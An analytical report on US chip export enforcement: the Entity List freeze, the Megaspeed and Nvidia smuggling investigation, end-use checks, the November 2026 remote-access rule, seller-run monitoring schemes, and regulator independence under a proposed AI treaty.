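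The Entity List is one of the main tools the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses against suspected smugglers. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled US goods to a listed company, and BIS will probably refuse it. According to the bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to prove a crime first, so a listing can restrict sales while investigators are still working out whether anyone broke the law.

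### Who decides what goes on the list

The End-User Review Committee, an interagency body, normally decides which companies to list. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. Formally, Commerce can neither veto an addition nor remove a company over another department's objection.

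Treasury secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account on 13 November 2026, telling CNBC that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, on the list "for months". They were the Treasury, State, the US Trade Representative and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). "But Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026).

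The bureau does not list the US Trade Representative as a member of the committee. If the Treasury took part in a vote, Bessent's other three agencies (Treasury, State and War) would have had three of the five votes, a majority. Without the Treasury, State and War would have had two of four votes and needed Energy's support. It isn't clear whether the committee ever voted on Megaspeed.

The committee's decision to add a company to the Entity List has no effect until Commerce publishes it as a rule. Reuters reported delays at this step in June 2026, in an article that Malay Mail ran as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Commerce was holding back the listing of more than 100 companies that the government had flagged as security risks. The committee had approved listing companies including the AI developer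 DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT in 2025, but Commerce had not published the decisions. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay and said that it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

Reports of the backlog rely on unnamed sources, but Bessent's on-the-record remark is consistent with them. He had a reason to blame another department, though, since the whole administration was facing criticism over Megaspeed. Together, the reports and his remark suggest that the voting rule gives other departments a say in who belongs on the list but no easy way to make Commerce publish it.

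### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, and bought up to $13 billion worth of Nvidia servers. US authorities suspected it of diverting some of the chips to China, which it denies. Its data centres in Southeast Asia also reportedly served Chinese customers such as Alibaba, though this was not in itself illegal.

The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises. News reports add other events. *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, summarises a New York Times story and covers a site visit in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, covers Nvidia's contacts with BIS and a request from the Justice Department.

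| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| September 2024 | US officials visit a data centre of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and find some chips still in boxes | New York Times, citing current and former officials |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
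| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check and interview an executive; Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement |
| Late summer 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, calls Kessler about the case | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department asks BIS to pause its work | Bloomberg, citing unnamed people |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List | Official filing |

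The boxed chips made officials suspicious but proved nothing, since a new data centre may have chips waiting to be installed. The joint statement confirms that the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) points out that the statement does not give the date when this happened. The statement also announces no charges against Megaspeed and does not mention the Entity List.

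#### Nvidia's contacts with investigators

In August 2025 Teter emailed the Commerce investigators to ask about the case and wrote that Kessler had authorised him to contact them. They declined to meet him and forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them to continue and follow procedure. The New York Times first reported this. Drudge Retort's *Commerce Dept. Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention*, which reposts the opening of the Times article, reports that some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia had violated procedure and could compromise the case. But NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports that there is no evidence Kessler ordered investigators to share information or change their findings.

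More seriously, Bloomberg's sources said that in the weeks after Teter's call, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a restriction that applied to no other company. Staff were also ordered not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in external communications. BIS responded that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". Orders like these should have left emails or memos that Congress could use to check the claims.

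#### Whether sales stopped

The joint statement's account of Nvidia's sales is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. According to the statement, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But in November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors that month, worth about $787 million. In mid-2026, Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity, according to a person familiar with the call. That publicity began only in October 2025.

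Nvidia often sells through hardware partners, so Megaspeed may have received chips that those partners had ordered before June. The ban may also not have covered some Megaspeed subsidiaries. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked Commerce whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and another Megaspeed company, and the joint statement does not address this. If the imports were new sales, Commerce had been relying on a private ban that did not work, which makes its failure to list Megaspeed harder to defend.

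#### The listing

Commerce cited a significant risk that Megaspeed would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users when it listed the company, according to the filing quoted by Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Commerce did not claim to have proved any diversion. The six other companies it listed included Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called Apex's inclusion "erroneous" and promised to challenge it.

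Experts disagree about how much the listing restricts Megaspeed. Commerce left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends Entity List controls to many goods made abroad with US technology. McGuire argued that without it the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's AI chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. The Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, and that BIS will now presume against granting Megaspeed a licence for them. If so, the omission matters mainly for weaker chips. McGuire acknowledged that the omission might be an oversight.

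Accounts also differ on whether Singapore's separate investigation is still open. Megaspeed said the investigation ended earlier in 2026 with no adverse action. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the US listing that it would continue. Two sources told reporters that Washington had given Singapore only limited help in tracing server shipments, and the joint statement does not address that complaint.

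### How long the Entity List stood still

Two CBS News articles give different lengths for the period in which nothing was added to the Entity List. One says 18 months, but *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* dates the last additions to 9 October 2025, which would make the gap a little over a year.

The Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules, supports the shorter figure. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 entities. Another rule, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), added 26 entities and three addresses, effective 8 October. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Megaspeed rule took effect when the government released it for public inspection, before its formal publication on 25 November 2026. If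 that release came on 23 November, the day of the filing, the gap after the October rule lasted 411 days, or about thirteen and a half months. The previous gap of more than a year was in 2008.

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips and promised a replacement. It did not formally rescind the rule until about eighteen months later, in November 2026, when it issued the new controls on remote access.

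The government also suspended the affiliates rule of September 2025, which would have reduced the need for new listings. Under the rule, any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies would automatically face the same restrictions. BIS had argued that without it, listed companies could evade controls by setting up new subsidiaries, which BIS then had to identify and list one by one. The suspension runs from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). During that year BIS again needed a separate listing for each such subsidiary, but it published no such listings.

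### Claims that officials cut investigations back

The allegations about investigations go beyond Megaspeed. CBS News interviewed four anonymous people with knowledge of internal decisions at Commerce. One said there had been "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and other companies, which officials cut back sharply after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Others said cases went away, or that their superiors discouraged them from pursuing large Nvidia customers. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that Lutnick had interfered in cases "completely false".

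The sources also said that frustrated investigators began taking leads to the FBI, and cited the case of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker. A former law enforcement official said the case began with Commerce's export enforcement staff. The Justice Department later charged the company's co-founder with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which he denies.

The charges make it more plausible that the original lead was serious. They don't show why the FBI became involved, since Commerce has to work with the Justice Department on any criminal case. The former official reasoned that investigators don't normally bring in a partner unless something is blocking them. This is an informed opinion, but others in the bureau may have seen the move as routine cooperation.

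CBS News also spoke to four former Commerce officials for its other article. Some of them may have spoken to CBS for both articles, so the two may have fewer than eight independent witnesses between them. Former staff may also resent the leaders they worked for. But officials who describe active cases risk their careers, and their accounts agree with Bloomberg's on one important point, that the obstruction came from the top of the bureau.

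Even if the figure of 50 or 60 is right, it doesn't show how many cases deserved to continue. As with the invented cloud company's 40 files, the useful comparison is with equally strong files on other companies, which Commerce holds.

#### The departments' figures

In Commerce's defence, the joint statement reports that prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. It also reports that monetary penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration.

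The prosecutions show that the government did not ignore chip smuggling altogether. But the Justice Department brings criminal charges, so the prosecutions are weaker evidence of how Commerce handled the cases it controlled. If the former officials are right, some prosecutions may have come from leads that investigators took elsewhere because Commerce had stalled them. The penalty figure is harder to interpret because the statement gives no underlying amounts. The figure also covers all export cases, and one very large settlement could account for most of the rise. For example, a single penalty of $170 million would raise a total of $10 million to $180 million, with no change in the number of companies penalised.

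#### How many chips reached China

The scale of smuggling suggests how much the bureau has missed. CBS News reports that Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the size of a trade that everyone involved tries to hide. Epoch put the smuggled computing power at roughly a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself, which works out to about a fifth of the total.

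The estimate covers all smuggling routes, not just Megaspeed. The news site The Information, citing sources close to the former Megaspeed executive, reported that at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips had gone to Chinese companies since 2023 through companies linked to her. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He added that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

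These figures can't show whether enforcement weakened under Lutnick, because Epoch's estimate combines 2024, when the Biden administration was in office, with 2025. A yearly series would be more useful, but it would also reflect changes in prices, Chinese demand and smugglers' skill.

### The government's share of chip sales

The US government gained a direct financial interest in some of the exports that BIS controls. In August 2025 the White House announced a deal under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips in China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). Later that year President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips to China, with the government receiving a 25% share. BIS licenses the individual buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia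 crisis spurs scrutiny of US agency that oversees chip curbs*.

If Chinese companies bought $10 billion worth of H200s, the US government would receive $2.5 billion, but only if BIS approved the licences. The revenue gives the bureau's superiors a reason to prefer approval in doubtful cases. It would also be a reason to pursue smugglers, because the government earns nothing from a smuggled chip and a Chinese company that can buy better chips illegally has less need for licensed H200s. This would not hold if officials feared that China would respond by blocking the legal purchases.

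Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, raised personal conflicts of interest at the hearing on 3 December. She said in her opening statement that Trump apparently owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family evidently held some too (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that he did not know of any stake held by Trump. Warren also listed Nvidia's donations to projects that Trump favoured and asked whether they explained Commerce's inaction, but she presented no evidence of an exchange.

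House Democrats are separately examining whether the interests of Cantor Fitzgerald, the Wall Street firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run, affected his decisions on chip exports. They have not found wrongdoing, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*. Before his confirmation in 2025, Lutnick promised to resign from Cantor and sell his stake in it, according to Business Recorder's *US Senate committee to hold Jan. 29 hearing on Trump commerce nominee*. If he kept that promise, he no longer has a direct stake in the firm, but his family may still have one.

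### Why BIS credited other departments with its own rule

BIS was under public attack when it credited its remote-access rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. Bessent had blamed Commerce on 13 November 2026, and BIS announced the rule three days later.

A likely reason for the attribution is that BIS wanted to distance itself from a rule that it had not chosen and that contradicted its earlier advice on renting out computing capacity. The attribution also let chip companies, many of which would dislike the rule, know where to complain. The Treasury could also have required it, since Treasury officials would gain from showing that they had acted where Commerce had not. MeriTalk reports the attribution but gives no reason for it, so both explanations are inferences.

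Either way, the drafting suggests that the White House and the Treasury could get BIS to produce a rule when they wanted one. BIS also listed Megaspeed ten days after Bessent's complaint, so it is hard to argue that the bureau lacked the practical means to act.

### Four explanations for the inaction

#### A pause requested by prosecutors

Prosecutors sometimes ask a regulator to wait because its actions could alert suspects or reveal evidence. The New York Times and Bloomberg reported such a request in the Megaspeed case, and the request could explain why BIS stopped its own investigation in late 2025.

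The reported request explains the missing listing less well. BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025, so it had several months to propose a listing before the request. The New York Times revealed the investigation in October 2025, and that month Senator Tom Cotton publicly asked Commerce to investigate the company, as Newsmax's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) reports. After that, a listing could hardly have alerted Megaspeed to the government's suspicions, although it might still have revealed some of the evidence. Commerce eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open. A request about one company also could not explain the missing listings for more than 100 others.

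#### A shortage of staff

Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left over 18 months, including the bureau's main expert on chips. Two of its most senior career officials, Matthew Borman and Eileen Albanese, left soon after Lutnick took office. The evidence for the other departures comes mainly from the former officials. A government registry showed three important posts vacant in November 2026, including the principal deputy positions for export administration and export enforcement.

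These staff losses would slow investigations and may explain some of the cases that seemed to fade away. But BIS added dozens of entities in September and October 2025, after Borman and Albanese had left. Publishing names that a committee has already approved takes much less work than investigating them. A staff shortage should also have slowed additions rather than stopped them for thirteen months.

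Several former officials blamed Kessler's management more than the number of staff. They said he insisted on approving even minor decisions, which were too many for one person to handle. A BIS spokesperson disputed similar accounts of mismanagement and said controlling the flow of information was normal in national security work. If the former officials are right, an overloaded superior could block enforcement without intending to help anyone, but overload would not easily explain delays limited to the Entity List.

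#### A trade-policy choice

Reuters' sources said that since late 2025 Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. On 16 November 2026 Trump said that Lutnick may have held off listing Megaspeed to avoid angering China. The suspension of the affiliates rule began at about the same time as the freeze and would also have pleased Beijing.

The range of companies that escaped listing supports this explanation. According to Reuters, they included makers of drones and robot dogs as well as companies that dealt in Nvidia chips. Protecting Nvidia would not require leniency towards a supplier of Russian drones. When Commerce resumed listings, it added companies only in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and none in China.

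A policy of not listing more Chinese companies could be lawful, because the test for listing covers foreign policy interests as well as national security, and a president may reasonably decide that a trade agreement is worth more than adding a few companies to the list. The government announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in the Federal Register, with start and end dates, but BIS would not confirm that it had stopped listing Chinese companies. As a result, Congress could not debate the policy and suppliers could not plan for it. Suppliers may have kept selling to companies that a government committee had already judged dangerous.

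Trade policy also leaves some facts unexplained. Ten of the 29 entries in October 2025 were in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, so a freeze aimed only at China should have allowed some additions elsewhere. In Megaspeed's case, Bessent named the US Trade Representative among the agencies that wanted the listing. If the office that handles trade negotiations supported the listing, Commerce's concern for those negotiations is a weaker excuse.

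#### Capture by Nvidia

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a policy shift that the industry deliberately helped to cause. The end of listings and some of Nvidia's lobbying are documented, but the connection between them is not. Kessler's reported interest in having Huang speak at the bureau's annual conference suggests that he wanted good relations with Nvidia, but many regulators invite the companies they oversee to speak.

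The reported restriction on contacts with Nvidia would be much stronger evidence. Trade policy towards China does not clearly explain why staff would need approval before questioning one American company, and the order reportedly came soon after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, the head of the bureau. An innocent explanation is that Kessler may have wanted to coordinate overlapping requests to Nvidia. The wording and date of the order, if it exists, would help to show whether that explanation is right.

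Leniency towards Nvidia might also have begun with the government. Trump wanted American companies to sell more AI chips abroad, and he pressed Nvidia's board to bring Huang back after Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Officials who knew the president's views might have protected Nvidia without the company asking them to. Japan's nuclear regulator was in a similar position, inside a ministry that wanted nuclear power to grow.

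The evidence best supports a deliberate halt to listings, most likely driven mainly by trade policy. The claim that officials also protected Nvidia from investigation is plausible, but it relies on unnamed sources and has been flatly denied. Individual lapses are the least likely explanation, because investigators had obtained records and visited sites, several said they wanted to continue, and their superiors reportedly made the decisions to stop.

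Some of the missing evidence may soon become public. CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* reports that on 3 December the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear voluntarily on 17 December. Its chairman, Tim Scott, has also demanded that Commerce preserve all its documents about Nvidia and Megaspeed. The most useful would be the committee's votes on Megaspeed, any written request from prosecutors to delay a listing, and BIS's recorded reasons for closing each Nvidia-related case.

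## Chip checks that depend on the host government or the seller

American officials who want to count chips in a Malaysian or Chinese data centre need the host government's consent. They also need a list of the chips that should be inside, which often comes from the seller. An adverse finding may hurt both the host government, which wants data centres, and the seller, which wants to sell chips.

### How an end-use check works

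To start an end-use check, BIS usually picks a shipment from export records, which name the buyer and the address, and asks to visit. Its officers compare the equipment they find with the records, ask staff how they use it, and report whether the answers match the buyer's declaration. In China, BIS arranges these visits through the commerce ministry, so the government learns of each request before the officers arrive.

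The host government can delay the visit, which gives an operator time to borrow chips to replace missing ones. It can also control the visit by choosing the date, keeping the officers to one hall, or sending its own officials along, whose presence may discourage employees from speaking freely. It can also refuse the visit, most easily by never answering the request. A government can do any of this for innocent reasons, since few governments let foreign investigators roam freely. The United States, for example, would be very unlikely to let Chinese investigators do so.

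Even a successful visit can show only that the chips are in the building that day. Someone in Beijing could still be using them over the internet.

### Deadlines for blocked checks in China

On 7 October 2022, BIS set deadlines for host governments to allow checks. If a government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS has been unable to check. After another 60 days without cooperation, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* reports that BIS added 31 parties to the Unverified List that day, all in China. For parties already on the list, the second 60-day period began at once, so BIS could start moving them to the Entity List from 6 December.

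BIS also changed the legal test for listing to cover a "sustained lack of cooperation" by a host government. The law firm Paul Hastings noted that BIS could now list a company purely because of what its home government had done. The company would struggle to challenge the decision because the facts behind it might be entirely outside its control.

The policy is harsh on an innocent company, but it addresses a real problem. A ministry faces few consequences for ignoring a letter from Washington, but the country's companies can lose their American suppliers, so they will press the ministry to reply. BIS also doesn't have to prove why the ministry stayed silent. China let some of the delayed checks go ahead over the following months, and BIS took companies off the Unverified List after completing their checks.

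The threat is weaker against a company that has little to lose. A front company set up for one shipment may not care if BIS lists it later, and a government hiding one important diversion may accept the harm to a few other firms. The threat also depends on BIS carrying it out. BIS added nobody to the Entity List in the thirteen months to November 2026, so the second deadline had no visible consequence during that time.

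For some chips, the United States has since asked Chinese buyers to do part of the checking. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows licensed sales to China if, among other conditions, the buyer uses "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The buyer earns money from the users it is supposed to turn away, and BIS officers may again need the ministry's help to check its records.

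Journalists have found restricted chips in China without relying on end-use checks. A company in Shanghai pledged one of Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each, as security for a loan of about $14 million. Bloomberg found the rack in Chinese regulatory filings and traced its serial number through a public warranty database to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. In 2025, before the pledge, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had played down smuggling, saying that the largest systems weigh nearly two tons and that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully", as Fortune reported.

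The borrower had ties to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted chips to the site. The filings don't show how the rack reached Shanghai. They are useful evidence because the borrower produced them to get a loan, not for an export inspector.

### What the remote-access rule asks of data centres

The US rule of November 2026 requires chip sellers to collect customer records from data centres in order to identify remote users. The records must cover indirect ownership and control, so a Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese.

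Four GB300 racks are enough to cross the rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for customers from China and other restricted countries (National Law Review, 2026). The rule can also apply when a customer from an unrestricted country trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one, if the seller has reason to know this (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

Data centre operators have duties even if they had no part in importing the chips. If an operator starts renting to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its authorisation. Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. According to WilmerHale, the legal basis for this is uncertain, because BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access and Congress has not passed that bill.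 An operator facing a penalty could argue that BIS never had the power to impose one.

Many of Nvidia's partners may have to change their business. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. This cap would keep a partner below an older limit, which BIS says applies when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. But 49% of 4,000 H100s is 1,960 chips, or about 31 million TPP, more than two and a half times the new threshold. At the 49% cap, a data centre with about 1,550 H100s would cross that threshold.

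The weak point is verification, because sellers have more reason to collect customer records than to check whether they are true. If a data centre refuses to provide records, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, so a data centre that wants chips has to provide them. But the seller's liability depends on what it knows, so a complete and plausible file helps to protect it even if the customer lied. Awareness of a high probability of prohibited use also counts as knowledge, though BIS may find that hard to prove.

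BIS could check the records against usage logs, but only if the operator handed over genuine logs. An officer who counts racks can't see who rents them or whether several sites work as one pool, in which case the rule adds their computing power together. Three GB300 racks provide about 11.7 million TPP, just under the threshold. An operator with ten linked sites of that size could falsely describe them as separate and offer Chinese customers ten times that amount without a licence.

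The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent the same computing power from a data centre there without triggering the rule.

### What Malaysia knows about its own chips

In June 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was training AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the trade ministry said that servers with such chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centres could make their own commercial decisions within that law. Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance, probing Chinese firm’s alleged use of Nvidia AI* (2025) also reports that the ministry was neutral on unilateral sanctions but advised companies to respect other countries' export controls and offered to help foreign governments monitor sensitive goods.

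Since July 2025, exporters have needed a permit to send US AI chips out of Malaysia. Importers still need no licence to bring them in, and data centres do not have to reveal who uses them. Malaysia now plans a law that would require companies that want to build data centres to declare the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they are importing, Reuters reported. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry would also collect customer information "on an ongoing basis", The Straits Times reported.

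Most of these facts would come from the operators, some of whom may not have them. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was a tenant in other companies' buildings and brought its own servers and chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. In a declaration about such a tenant, the landlord would repeat what the tenant had told it. Many operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their customers.

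Johari had offered to confirm information about chips for US authorities, but on 1 December 2026 he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A US list would presumably draw on the records of Nvidia and its distributors. If Malaysia then used the list to confirm where the chips were, both governments would be relying on the seller's information and would overlook any chip the seller had missed.

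Johari's admission suggests ignorance more than concealment, since a minister who wanted to hide diverted chips would be unlikely to tell Parliament that nobody was counting them. But the government may also benefit from not knowing, since industry sources estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. On 10 November, Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later, his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and said it was checking customs records for re-exported chips.

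A host government can avoid acting, without ever refusing to help, by waiting for a formal request. The exporting country can contribute to this inaction by sharing little information. Singapore's authorities said publicly on 12 November that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts for Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. A host may fail to find diverted chips because it doesn't know which chips to look for.

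### Buyers and sellers as monitors

Companies have begun to offer their own monitoring. The monitors in all four arrangements have something to lose if they report a violation.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who else can examine it | Cost to the monitor of reporting a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records under the US rule | The data centre, with copies for the seller | BIS, on request | A customer for the data centre, further sales for the seller |
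| Malaysia's planned disclosures | Operators and the ministry | US authorities, by asking Malaysia | Investment and tax revenue |
| G42's framework in the UAE | G42 | US officials, through a shared view | Possibly its supply of US chips |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia's cloud service | The customer, and BIS during an audit | A customer |

A monitor that misses a violation suffers consequences only if somebody else finds out. It therefore has more reason to be honest when a journalist, a rival or a foreign government might check the same chips.

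#### G42's assurance framework

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced plans in February 2026 to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for the advanced US chips in its data centres. The next day Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee. He said G42 would use cryptographic tracking and checks on users to give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to its clusters in the UAE, according to Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*.

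That was a generous description of a voluntary plan G42 had announced one day earlier. Helberg also called the UAE a major investor that had pledged to put $1.4 trillion into the United States, so his government had its own reasons to be satisfied. G42 has a strong motive to prevent violations because it needs American permission to buy chips, but the same motive could lead it to hide any it fails to prevent.

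Cryptographic tracking can make it hard to alter a chip's record, but it can't reveal who is behind a customer's account. The framework's value will therefore depend on whether US officials can get the underlying records and choose which sites to inspect, or can see only what G42 puts on a shared screen.

The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts transactions that involve only preapproved companies. For those transactions, BIS no longer reviews a licence application for each shipment and has to rely more on the companies' own monitoring.

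#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* noted that the announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet three House committees behind closed doors. Nvidia had made the tool generally available that May as a free service that also monitors the health of customers' GPUs.

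According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the data centre installs a small open-source program on its servers to read technical data from the chips and send it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Fleet Intelligence can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

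Customers can use the tool's results to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. This helps an honest data centre prove its compliance, but a dishonest one might leave the tool off some of its servers, and Nvidia would notice only if it knew how many chips the site should have. The tool's location data also doesn't identify who uses the chips remotely.

Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, although Epoch's total also includes chips from other manufacturers and chips in the United States. Nvidia did not give a timetable, explain how it would verify location, or disclose any penalties for customers that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

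Nvidia is also appointing a chief compliance officer, who will report to Huang, the chief executive, and to the board. Reporting to the board offers some protection if Huang wants to keep a large customer. The company's head of security will report to Huang, so he will still oversee both of the people most likely to report a problem.

#### The missing chips at Megaspeed

Nvidia told the US government that it had inspected the data centres of Megaspeed, a large customer, and found the hardware where it was supposed to be. But according to Business Today, trade records that Bloomberg analysed indicated that Nvidia's inventory calculations had missed 50,000 chips, which Megaspeed had obtained through Nvidia's hardware partners. That is half the number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence now covers.

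An honest inspection can miss whatever the list leaves out, as with Iraq's list of declared sites. Such a gap can be innocent, because when a server manufacturer buys chips and resells them, Nvidia's sales records may show only the manufacturer. But Nvidia knew it sold through partners, so it should have asked them for their records before assuring the government that everything was in place.

Nvidia later said it had inspected additional warehouses that contained the missing hardware, but it declined to say how many chips it found there. A count close to 50,000 would largely settle the matter, but a count of 30,000 would leave 20,000 chips unexplained. Without the figure, outsiders had to take Nvidia's word for the second inspection, as they had for the first.

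An adverse report on such a large customer would have put a great deal of Nvidia's business at risk. That gave Nvidia a motive to inspect superficially but doesn't prove that it did. In other cases Nvidia has accepted some loss of business. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the company had cut its list of authorised customers in Asia and sent inspectors into the field to check that buyers were genuine. It did so under outside pressure, which suggests that a seller's checks work better when someone else monitors the results.

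### Can competence replace independence?

Under a treaty, a national regulator would have to report on its own country's AI developers. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators would license large training runs and could shut down projects, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

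A critic of the proposal argued in 2025 that China's political system leaves little room for such regulators. Ministries and the companies they support can pressure an agency, which may start by under-reporting one training run or being lenient on one safety test. These concessions could add up until a laboratory was close to building a system the treaty prohibits. By then the regulator might be complicit, or it might no longer know what was happening.

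Local officials' careers benefit from growth, investment and prestige, so they may want to protect a successful AI laboratory in their region. They could delay inspections or filter the information that reaches Beijing. The central government could then send other countries false reports even if it wanted to comply with the treaty.

The critic did not conclude that a treaty with China was hopeless, and suggested aiming for competence, transparency and outside oversight instead of independence. He or she pointed to China's civil nuclear sector, where IAEA inspectors work alongside national agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. For AI, an international body could give local officials equipment and training, which would also let it monitor them tactfully. The critic also considered giving the central Party authorities a larger role, but conceded that this conflicts with independent regulation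 and has its own risks.

#### How far the examples carry

The examples are better evidence that Chinese regulators lack independence than that they would be lenient. In one example, regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, in 2020, days before trading was due to begin. If politics influenced that decision, it made the regulators stricter.

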